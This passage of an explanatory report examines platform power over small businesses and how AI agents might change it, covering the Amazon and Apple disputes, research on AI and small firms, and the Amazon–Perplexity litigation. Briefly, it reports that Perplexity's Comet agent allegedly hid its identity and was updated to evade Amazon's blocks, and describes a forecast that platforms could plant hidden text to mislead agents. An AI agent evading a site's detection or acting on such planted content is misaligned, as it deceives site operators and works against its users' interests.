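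The FTC sued Amazon again in August 2026, this time over advertising. Amazon sells sponsored listings by auction, and the price a winner pays is supposed to depend on the next-highest bid. If the shop bids $2 for a click and its nearest rival bids $1.20, the shop should pay about $1.20. The FTC alleges that Amazon secretly added a minimum price, which an internal document called an "invented auction participant". With a hidden minimum of $1.80, the shop would pay $1.80 and think another seller had bid that much.

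The FTC and 22 US states allege that Amazon's ad sales practices cost advertisers $20 billion or more, according to Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026). More than 500,000 small and medium-sized businesses were among those overcharged, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Joins FTC Lawsuit Against Amazon for Deceptive Advertising Prices* (2026). Amazon answers that advertisers base their bids on the sales they get, whatever the auction's rules, and that average winning bids for sponsored products in search fell by half between 2019 and 2025. If so, the ads may have been worth what many sellers paid, but sellers could not check the price because only Amazon could see the other bids.

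Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, shows how a platform can keep its commission after losing in court. Apple usually takes 15% to 30% of what users spend inside apps, and it used to bar developers from pointing users to cheaper ways to pay. In 2021 a judge ordered it to allow links to outside payment pages. Apple allowed them in 2024 but charged 12% to 27% on the resulting purchases, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). A developer who paid Apple 27% and a card processor about 3% would have saved nothing over the usual 30% commission.

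The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and stopped the new charge. An appeals court agreed that December that Apple had violated the order, but it also ruled that Apple deserves some payment for the use of its intellectual property, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours* reports that Apple has since proposed 15%. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) sets oral argument for January 11, 2027. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) notes that, for now, purchases through links in US apps carry no Apple fee. The Commission's 2026 fine against Google was partly for similar conduct in its app store. The Commission found that Google had kept developers from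 freely promoting cheaper offers elsewhere, and had charged too much for too long when they did send customers away.

Businesses may have been better off with these platforms despite the high fees. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, reported in his 2019 letter to shareholders that independent sellers' share of merchandise sales on Amazon had grown from 3% in 1999 to 58% in 2018. Many of those sellers could never have reached so many customers alone. But sellers would also keep joining if shoppers had stopped looking anywhere else, as in the earlier example of the merchant left with one direct buyer. Growth in the number of sellers or in their sales doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to know what the same sellers earn after fees and what they could now earn elsewhere.

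### Selling what the sellers sell

Amazon can see which of its sellers' products do well and start selling them itself. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu tracked more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon and Amazon did not. Ten months later, Amazon was selling 3% of them. It tended to choose products that were already successful and to avoid those that took sellers a lot of effort to grow. Sellers who then had to compete with Amazon became less likely to expand on the platform. Shoppers paid less for shipping, and demand for the products rose, though Amazon may have picked some products whose sales would have grown anyway.

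Even three percent in ten months can hurt a small shop, because it may depend on one or two products. If one of the sewing-machine shop's 30 models brings in half of its profit, that is also the model Amazon is most likely to want. The shop is somewhat protected if it sells refurbished machines rather than new ones, because someone has to find and repair each refurbished machine.

Amazon also competes with sellers through its own brands, which are substitutes for their products rather than the same items. In the 2023 field experiment, when the extension hid these brands, people chose similar products at similar prices and didn't search any longer. But Farronato and colleagues estimate that removing the brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, by 5.4%, or 17 cents per search. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices.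 Amazon's brands therefore seem to hold rivals' prices down a little, which helps shoppers and slightly hurts the rivals.

Amazon's brands made up only 2.5% of the products that participants had bought on Amazon, whereas stores' own brands account for almost 20% of products sold in physical retail. A platform that sold more of its own goods could have larger effects in either direction. The estimates also cover only the short run and assume that no new products appear, so they would miss the harm to shoppers if sellers stopped developing products because they expected Amazon to enter their markets. Zhu and Liu's finding that affected sellers pull back makes this a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show how many products shoppers have lost as a result.

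### Losing access altogether

Deplatforming means removing a business or user from a platform, or cutting off the access it needs to operate. In January 2023, three months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company cut off Tweetbot, Twitterrific and other apps that people used instead of Twitter's own, without warning their makers. A week later, Twitter changed its developer rules to ban substitutes for its app. It then ended most free use of its API and introduced paid plans, which started at $100 a month and reportedly cost large customers $42,000 a month or more.

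Reddit got a similar result by raising its price. At the end of May 2023, it told Christian Selig, who made the popular Reddit app Apollo, that API access would cost $0.24 per 1,000 requests from July 1. Apollo made about seven billion requests a month, so Selig would have owed roughly $20 million a year. That was about $2.50 a month for the average user, which many might have been willing to pay. But some had already paid for a full year, and Selig had only a month to rebuild the business around a new price. He closed the app on June 30. Thousands of Reddit communities shut down temporarily in protest, but Reddit kept its price.

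Reddit's case for charging was stronger than Twitter's case for cutting people off without notice. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that the company shouldn't have to subsidise other businesses, and AI developers had been collecting its users' posts to train their models. Reddit kept access free for light users, for apps that help disabled people and for tools its volunteer moderators rely on. A few independent apps, including Relay and Narwhal, survived by charging subscriptions. But both companies had let developers build on free access for years, then changed the terms faster than many could adapt.

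Donato Cutolo and Martin Kenney had described this danger in *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurs* (2021). They argue that a business built on a platform is in a weaker position than an ordinary supplier with one big customer. The platform's owner writes the rules alone, can watch the business's transactions, and can change the business's terms or remove it at any time. The article argues from theory and known cases, so it can't show how often owners use these powers. It recommends, among other things, selling through several platforms and building a direct relationship with customers. That is good advice for the sewing-machine shop, but it would not have saved Apollo, because Selig already knew who his customers were and they still wanted to read Reddit.

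Platforms also have good reasons to remove businesses quickly. Amazon reported that in 2023 it stopped more than 700,000 attempts by bad actors to open seller accounts. Honest sellers gain when counterfeiters lose access, and a month's notice would give a fraudster another month to cheat people. But honest sellers whom the platform suspends by mistake lose their income just as suddenly.

Some removals are harder to judge. Apple removed *Fortnite* from its App Store in 2020 after Epic added its own payment system, which broke Epic's contract by avoiding Apple's commission. A platform can use removal to enforce the other kinds of control, and a business that has seen another removed may accept a higher fee without complaint.

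### What had changed when platforms turned on businesses

These businesses had depended on platforms for years before the worst treatment began, so dependence made the harm possible but doesn't explain its timing. A platform has a new reason to mistreat businesses it used to welcome when it starts to offer a competing product. Google changed its rankings when it had a weak comparison service to promote, and Twitter banned substitutes for its own app, where it showed people ads.

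Pressure for revenue can also lead a platform to squeeze the businesses that depend on it, even if the platform is far from dominant. Twitter was losing advertisers and had taken on heavy debt when it began charging for access. Reddit had never made an annual profit and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it did the same. Competition between agent platforms may therefore protect dependent businesses less than it seems to, because a platform that is losing to its rivals might squeeze them to survive.

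The harm was also greater where businesses couldn't tell customers about an alternative. Apple and Google restricted links to cheaper offers, and the FTC alleges that Amazon penalised sellers for having them. Comparison sites listed on page four of search results couldn't contact people who never scrolled that far. If the allegations about Amazon's auctions are true, secrecy also helped Amazon, because sellers couldn't object to a charge they didn't know about.

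Legal remedies came slowly in every case that reached a court or regulator. The Commission ordered Google to stop more than nine years after its conduct began, and a judge ended Apple's charge on links almost five years after Epic sued. Apollo had one month's notice of Reddit's new API prices. A large company can withstand years of delay, but a small one may close long before it wins.

Platforms were gentler with businesses they couldn't easily replace. Amazon mostly left alone the products that needed a lot of work from sellers, and Reddit spared the tools its unpaid moderators used to keep the site running.

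## How much have AI agents helped small firms and individuals?

Sellers put up with Amazon's fees because Amazon brought them customers. Small firms will put up with a lot from agent platforms too if agents make them money, and the abilities that agents offer are quickly getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls 13-fold a year. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question. If customers' questions cost the same to answer, the monthly bill for a shop that gets 1,000 of them a month would have fallen from about $300 to $0.40.

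The price of a new level of AI ability falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and two years later is falling by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented that AI companies have been making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in price. If so, some of the fall could reverse.

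*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in prices. It tracks the list prices of models across the whole market, adjusted for ability, rather than only the cheapest model that can do the job. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the adjusted price per token (a fragment of text, often a short word) fell by about 40% a year. The average list price rose slightly, so all of that fall came from new models being better. From January to July 2026, the adjusted price didn't fall at all. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but had too little data to rule one out.

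A shop therefore gets the 13-fold fall only if it keeps asking for the same thing. If it has to follow its competitors to the newest model, its bill may hardly fall.

### Revenue, hiring and new firms

The best evidence that AI can raise a young firm's revenue is a randomised trial of 515 startups, described in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). Every startup got access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Some startups also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

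The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, which should help them bargain with investors.

Because both groups had AI, the trial measured the value of knowing where to use it and provides little evidence about the value of access itself. The firms were high-growth startups on a ten-week program, and doubling revenue is easier for a firm with very little revenue. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup gained less than the average.

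AI can even hurt some owners. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an early trial of an AI business adviser in Kenya. In 2023, the researchers recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as car washes and food businesses, and gave half of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. They detected no average effect. But revenue and profits rose by 15% for owners who had been doing well and fell by nearly 10% for those who had been struggling, according to the summary in MIT Sloan Management Review. The struggling owners had followed generic or misleading advice. Models have improved a lot since 2023, but owners still have to judge which of an agent's suggestions suit their business.

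Small sellers can also gain from AI they don't control. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments on a large international shopping platform, most of whose sellers are small businesses. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%, compared with offering no live help. Better search and product descriptions raised sales by 2% to 3%, and AI-written advertising titles had no detectable effect. Smaller and newer sellers seemed to gain more, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this. The platform chose, built and ran all of these tools, so the sellers' gains did not make them less dependent on it.

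AI also seems to help people start firms. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied more than 12 million business registrations in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided cities into small areas and compared those where someone had filed an AI patent before 2020 with those where no one had. After ChatGPT came out, the areas with AI patents gained about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in the country. All the increase came from small firms, while the number of new large firms fell. Founding teams shrank, and more founders were first-time entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that AI lowers the cost of starting a firm, but a registration doesn't show that the firm survived or made money.

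Startups built around AI also have 25% fewer people than other American startups of the same age and industry but are worth about as much, according to the study *AI-Native Firms*. These small firms seem to be doing work that once needed a larger staff. However, The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that their hires tend to be senior people from elite universities, who already had good opportunities before AI.

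Evidence on ordinary small firms is weaker. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that in a survey by QuickBooks, which sells accounting software to small firms, 43% of American small and midsize businesses that use AI said it had raised their revenue, and 2% said it had lowered it. But owners can't see what their revenue would have been without AI. A separate QuickBooks report found that American firms with fewer than ten employees lost 49,100 jobs in 2025, which could mean that agents were replacing staff or that it was a hard year. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in business, lists a study of European and American firms from 2019 to 2024 that found adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%, but mostly in large firms. Most agents came after those years, and they might suit small firms better because they require fewer technical staff.

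Even the latest agents can't reliably take over a whole job. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test of six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from the research group's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee. A two-person shop can give an agent a lot of work, but one of the two still has to check it.

### More apps, but no more users

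Software developers have used agents longer and more heavily than most people, so their experience is the best evidence of how far the gains extend. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, most of whom would not have had the tools.

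Developers who used every type of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. Agents that work alongside a developer helped the least active developers most, which supports the idea that AI narrows the gap between small and large producers.

Releases rose less than coding because people still have to review, test and launch the software. Suppose a project takes 20 hours of writing code and 20 hours of other work. An agent that wrote the code instantly would save half the time, so the developer could finish at most twice as many projects. If the agent also produced ten times as much code to review, the gain might be smaller.

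Very small firms may have fewer of these bottlenecks. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes making teams smaller as an obvious first step for companies that adopt AI, because small teams have fewer coordination problems. A two-person firm is already small, but it still needs customers, and agents haven't created more of those for app makers. Apple's App Store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. To measure use, Demirer and colleagues counted the ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The total stayed roughly flat, so the average new app got far fewer ratings. The share with fewer than ten rose from 79% to 86%.

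Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are bad or people just haven't found them. Their figures also leave out software that firms write for themselves, such as the system the Tennessee trucking firm built to replace its vendor's. More supply also sometimes helps customers. The paper cites research showing that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, and that readers benefited from the wider choice even though average quality fell.

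For a developer who hopes to make a living from an app, though, getting people to find it is now a bigger problem than writing the code. Agents have made her more productive but also more dependent on whoever decides which apps people see.

### Who keeps the gain

A tool that everyone can buy may raise everyone's output without raising anyone's profit. Suppose a freelance web designer charges $2,000 for a site that takes her 40 hours. She earns $50 an hour, the same as designers can earn in other work. An agent halves the time to 20 hours and costs its supplier $100 per site to run. The agent saves $1,000 worth of work, a gain of $900 per site after the running cost.

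If only one designer has the agent, she can still charge $2,000 and keep the whole gain. Once every designer has it, they undercut each other until they are back to $50 an hour. What happens to the $900 then depends on the suppliers.

| Who has the agent | Fee per site | Price of a site | Designer's hourly earnings | Who gets the $900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One designer, at cost | $100 | $2,000 | $95 | The designer |
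| Every designer, from competing suppliers | $100 | $1,100 | $50 | Customers |
| Every designer, from a single supplier | $1,000 | $2,000 | $50 | The supplier |

In the second row, a designer who refuses to use the agent must still sell her sites for $1,100. Each site takes her 40 hours, so she earns $27.50 an hour. Every designer therefore needs the agent, even though none earns more than before it existed. A small firm can become dependent on agents even if it gained from them only for a short time at the start.

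The designers do better if lower prices bring in many new clients. Each designer can now build twice as many sites. If clients want three times as many sites at $1,100, designers will be in short supply and can charge more. If clients want only a few more, some designers will have to leave the trade or accept less than $50 an hour. The App Store looks more like the second case, because the number of new apps grew much faster than their use.

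A firm can also keep its gain if it has something agents don't supply to everyone else, such as the sewing-machine shop's skill at finding and repairing old machines. If an agent takes over the shop's paperwork, the owners can repair more machines, and a competitor with the same agent can't easily copy their skill.

This is also a reason to be careful with trial results. The startups that learned where to use AI were competing with firms that mostly hadn't, and some of their extra revenue may have come from those firms. Fang and colleagues likewise warn that once the whole industry uses AI, competition could offset the gains they measured.

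There isn't yet good data on how customers, suppliers and small firms divide the gain. The falling prices that Roodman and Bye found suggest that competition passes most of the savings on older AI abilities to the businesses that buy them, and probably on to those businesses' customers. But Walker (2026) reports in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that startups built around AI are spending at least as much as ever, because their wage savings go to tokens. So AI suppliers are getting some of the money that used to go to employees, though they may pass much of it to the companies that provide their chips and data centers.

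Individuals probably gain most as customers. Someone who wants a simple website can now ask an agent to build it instead of hiring a designer. She saves most of the $1,100, but that saving isn't revenue for any small firm.

### When a few sellers take most of the work

In the web design example, many designers share the work because each has limited hours. An agent can do many jobs at once, so the seller with the best reputation might take them all. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) explored this possibility in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* by simulating an online marketplace where AI agents bid for work.

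In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The marketplace can't see an agent's true skill, so it ranks bids by public reputation and price:

score = q^0.6 ÷ x^0.4

Here q is the agent's reputation for that type of job, between 0 and 1, and x is its bid as a share of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 can bid the full budget, while a newcomer with 0.4 must bid about 35% of it to get the same score. Clients' tastes vary somewhat at random, so the newcomer still has a chance. But each job an agent does well improves its reputation, which helps it win the next one.

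Chiu and colleagues ran this market with 100 agents that chose at random, and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same and close to 1 if one gets nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of job. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score, because different agents could become known for different things. Letting agents take on more jobs at once made the market more unequal. Since the agents had no strategy, the inequality came from the market's rules rather than differences in skill.

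This suggests that small firms will share the gains more widely in trades with many niches, such as repairing particular kinds of old machine, than in trades where every client wants much the same thing. How widely the gains are shared also depends on whether clients can see what each firm is good at. A marketplace that gave each seller a single overall rating would make it harder for specialists to stand out.

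When Chiu and colleagues replaced the random agents with real AI models, GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, came first with 15% of the market, slightly more than GPT-5. It won mostly by bidding low. In another experiment, all the agents used GPT-5, but some were instructed to assess their own standing, watch their rivals and plan ahead. Those agents won 14.3% of the market each, compared with 9.7% for agents with a standard prompt to reason step by step. Better instructions might therefore help a small firm beat competitors that rent the same model, until those competitors copy them.

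The simulation is very different from a real market. It leaves out contracts, disputes and the cost of running the models, and in the main experiments a formula determined how well each agent did its work. Chiu and colleagues say it can show the direction of an effect but not how large it would be in practice.

The marketplace's rules also changed who gained. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut each other, and winning bids fell from 71% of the client's budget to 61% on average across several versions of the market. The agents also tended to spend less time training. Paying them based on the quality of their work generally led them to train more and left clients better off. The owner of a real marketplace would choose these rules, and could decide to show prices because clients like low bids, even if the small firms behind the agents earned less.

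## Could AI agents weaken the platforms that already exist?

The owner of a marketplace can set its rules only as long as buyers and sellers need the marketplace, and agents might reduce that need. If a shopper's agent can find every shop that sells refurbished sewing machines, compare them, and settle terms with each shop's agent, the shopper has less reason to go through Amazon, and the shops have less reason to pay Amazon's fees. Agents would then take power from one of the largest gatekeepers in the economy, the opposite of what the centralization claim predicts.

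### The case for cutting out the marketplace

The argument starts from transaction costs, the costs of using a market, which the economist Ronald Coase used to explain why firms exist. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), lists the main ones as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Agents could do much of this work very cheaply. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once, or start negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027, because its time costs almost nothing.

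Marketplaces make money by reducing the same costs. Rothschild and colleagues point out that Amazon makes sellers follow its formats and shoppers use its interface, which lets huge numbers of strangers trade with each other. People often don't switch providers when they would have to start again with a stranger. Someone who would like a new tax preparer, for example, may not bother because she would have to explain her finances again. If her agent could explain them to any preparer's agent in ordinary language, neither side would need a standard form or a company to run it. In principle, agents could then make two-sided platforms unnecessary.

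Suppose the sewing-machine shop needs $170 for a machine. A shopper could buy it from the shop's own website, but finding the machine that way would take her two hours, which she values at $40 in total. She also values a marketplace's refund guarantee at $10. She would therefore pay up to $220 on a marketplace that finds the machine at once, and the marketplace could keep up to $50 of that. If an agent can do the same search for $1 of computing, she would pay at most $181 on the marketplace, which could then keep at most $11.

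The marketplace survives in this example, but it earns nearly all of its fee from the guarantee. Rothschild and colleagues likewise expect some intermediaries to last because they vouch for sellers, settle disputes or sell insurance.

The example also assumes the shop is free to charge $170 on its own site. If Amazon punishes sellers for lower prices elsewhere, as the FTC alleges, the agent may search the whole web and find no lower price.

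Price differences between shops mostly persisted after the internet made search easier, although many economists had expected them to disappear. Shahidi and colleagues explain why. When products differ, easier search helps people find the one they like best, and they may pay more for it. Sellers also found ways to make their prices harder to compare. Agents may be more effective against businesses that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers pick the wrong contract for their usage.

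### Who lets the agent in, and whom it serves

Agents can cut out a marketplace only if businesses give them access and the agents work for their users. Rothschild and colleagues describe this as one possible future, a "web of agents" in which consumers and businesses own and manage their agents, and any agent can deal with any other. Companies and governments would first have to agree on standards, including ways for agents to find and trust each other. Today's agents mostly click through websites built for people, and websites that depend on advertising may not want them. Meta took a closed approach in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its own platforms could reach.

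Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shopper's own agent can compare all the sites and carry her preferences between them, but a platform can slow it down or give it worse data. A platform's agent works better on that platform but may steer her towards what the platform wants to sell. Platforms might eventually require outside agents to go through the platform's own agent.

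The term "bring-your-own" overstates shoppers' independence, because few people will build an agent and most will use one that belongs to a company like Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. Shahidi and colleagues expect some agents to be free and funded entirely by advertising. A shopper who leaves Amazon for one of these agents would still be relying on an advertising business.

### Why a platform would fight back

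A company that sells its users' attention has an obvious reason to keep AI agents out. *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about companies that are the main gateway to other people's products or information, such as Amazon in shopping and Google in search. These companies get power from deciding what users see and recording what they do. An agent threatens both sources of power because it can go straight to the product without looking at the ads, and the platform then records the agent's requests instead of the shopper's own browsing. Merchants might start paying the agent's owner for attention rather than the platform.

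Lin and colleagues consider three ways a platform could respond to AI agents. It can build its own agent, but an agent confined to one company's services can't plan a trip that needs a flight, a hotel and a taxi. The platform can charge for its API, but that doesn't stop agents that click and scroll like a person. The remaining option is sabotage. For example, a platform could put text or images on its pages that people wouldn't notice but that would mislead an agent. Lin and colleagues forecast sabotage but don't recommend it.

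"Compelled" is too strong for what they show. Their evidence that agents are already hurting platforms is thin. They cite the fall of Google's share of global search below 90%, which could have other causes. They also accept that both sides can gain, for example when an agent finds a product and the platform handles the payment. They call sabotage "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one".

Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some online retailers have accepted shopping agents while others, including Amazon, have blocked them. Walmart let AI agents shop for its customers in October 2026, with purchase approvals and privacy safeguards (Sunil, *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*, 2026). A store with fewer online shoppers than Amazon may gain more from the customers agents bring than it loses in advertising revenue.

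### Amazon against Perplexity

The longest fight so far is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Amazon traces it to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" was placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Amazon says that it noticed Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection.

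Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human shopper, while Perplexity said Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling. Websites can recognise an agent if it sends a label called a user-agent string, but Comet didn't send one that revealed the Assistant. SCC Online reports that Amazon said such a label would let it block the Assistant. Perplexity therefore had a good reason not to identify its agent, whether or not doing so was justified.

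On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's password-protected systems while the case continued. She held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, not just a customer's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). About a week later, an appeals court suspended the order, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

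That court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the injunction on August 4. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges read "access" as something a person does by entering a computer system, so in their view the user was accessing Amazon and the Assistant was her tool.

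The judges also doubted that Amazon would suffer serious harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this concern weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns didn't convince them either. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, called the ruling a win for user control.

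Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling came at an early stage of one case and covers only two anti-hacking laws and an agent that reaches Amazon through the user's computer. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, read it too broadly, as meaning that no statute lets retailers bar traffic from AI shopping agents. If an AI company's own servers contacted the store directly, the company might be the one accessing it. The ruling made it harder to punish Perplexity for entering the store, but it did not require Amazon to let any agent in.

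Amazon can still block AI agents. On September 20, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up about Amazon's Conditions of Use, which all customers have accepted and which bar unauthorised agents. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is close to the motive Lin and colleagues would expect.

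The day after the Muse block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Contract law may be awkward to use in court, since the people who accepted Amazon's conditions are its own customers and Amazon has little to gain from suing them. But Amazon can block agents without going to court. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had moved to block two OpenAI crawlers, including the one ChatGPT uses to look things up when someone asks a question. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

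The Muse block also casts some doubt on the claim that platforms can hardly detect agents that click like people. Amazon recognised at least one that, by its own account, didn't announce itself. But if Amazon's allegations about Comet are true, an agent's maker can keep changing its software to get past a block, so perhaps neither side will win permanently.

Amazon's motive is hard to establish. SiliconANGLE suggested in 2025 that the dispute might be mainly about tens of billions of dollars in advertising. In November 2026, Amazon said that outside agents don't threaten its advertising business and that existing tools don't yet make shopping more convenient, according to Sostav's *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов* (2026). Both could be right, since a tool that few people use can't do much damage to advertising now but might later.

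Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on November 17 that the company hadn't permanently ruled out outside agents. IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026) reports that Amazon might allow them if they gave shoppers a good experience. Amazon would presumably decide what counts as good. It could also ask for a share of each sale or require agents to show its sponsored products, and a large AI company could probably meet those terms more easily than a startup.

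### Meta's two positions

Meta wants its agent to have access to Amazon's store, but it has tried to keep other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. In October 2025, it changed the rules of the API that businesses use to send WhatsApp messages to ban general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, starting in January 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer its own customers. Meta said it had built the API for that kind of customer service and that chatbots were straining its systems. But the ban also left Meta AI, its own assistant, without those competitors in an app that people open many times a day.

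When European regulators objected, Meta offered to let rival assistants back in for a fee on the messages they send. If the fee were five cents a message, an assistant's maker would owe Meta $10 a month for a user who gets 200 replies, and that user may be paying nothing. Meta owes no outside company such a fee for its own assistant, Meta AI. A fee like this can keep a competitor out as effectively as a ban, much as Reddit's API price forced Apollo to shut down.

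On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access for rival assistants while its investigation continues. Requiring Meta to carry its rivals goes further than the Ninth Circuit did when it let Perplexity keep trying to access Amazon's store without an injunction. The outcomes differ because the American judges were deciding who had accessed a computer, while the Commission was deciding whether a powerful company was shutting out competitors. Proposals for a general legal right to use an agent would give users something closer to the European result.

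The order came about eight months after Meta announced the ban and five months after the ban took effect. That is quick compared with the nine years Google's rivals waited, but it could still be too slow for a small company whose assistant exists only inside WhatsApp. OpenAI can wait because people can still use ChatGPT in its own app. The order is also temporary, so a startup that builds on free access now may lose it when the investigation ends.

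### Dispersed power or a new middleman

A weaker Amazon would not necessarily make the sewing-machine shop more independent. In the earlier example, the agent cut the marketplace's highest fee from $50 to $11. Suppose the marketplace then closed because it couldn't operate on $11 a sale. The shopper's only alternative to her agent would be the two-hour search, so the agent's owner could take up to $39 for the same sale. She would pay about the same price as when she searched by hand, and the agent's owner would keep the difference. She and the shop would gain only if she could easily switch to another agent, or if the marketplace stayed open and kept the agent's fee down.

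Large companies are best placed to run the new service. Rothschild and colleagues say Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta could extend their existing marketplaces to agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic could start their own. OpenAI already has a large audience. Its crawlers help answer about 50 million shopping questions a day, according to a paper by its economists that Modern Retail cites. Lin and colleagues warn against assuming that either platforms or agent providers represent users' interests.

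There is still a real chance that power will disperse while the old and new gatekeepers fight. If Muse can't buy from Amazon, it has to send its users elsewhere, and the sewing-machine shop might make a sale on its own website without paying Amazon anything. The shop could sell through Amazon to people who shop there and through agents to people who don't, and threaten to favour whichever treats it better. But as with two rival agents, the threat works only if Amazon and the agents share many customers, and Amazon's block could split shoppers into those who use agents and those who use Amazon.

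Agents may do the most damage to platforms weaker than Amazon. Amazon can turn agents away because many shoppers will come to it anyway. A small marketplace for old sewing machines can't count on that, since shoppers who rely on agents might never notice it was missing from their results. It would have to let agents in, and it would then lose some advertising revenue as well as sales that buyers and sellers arranged directly. If many small marketplaces closed for this reason, shops would have fewer alternatives to Amazon and to the companies that own the agents.

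## How concentrated are the markets for models and agents, and how hard is it to switch?

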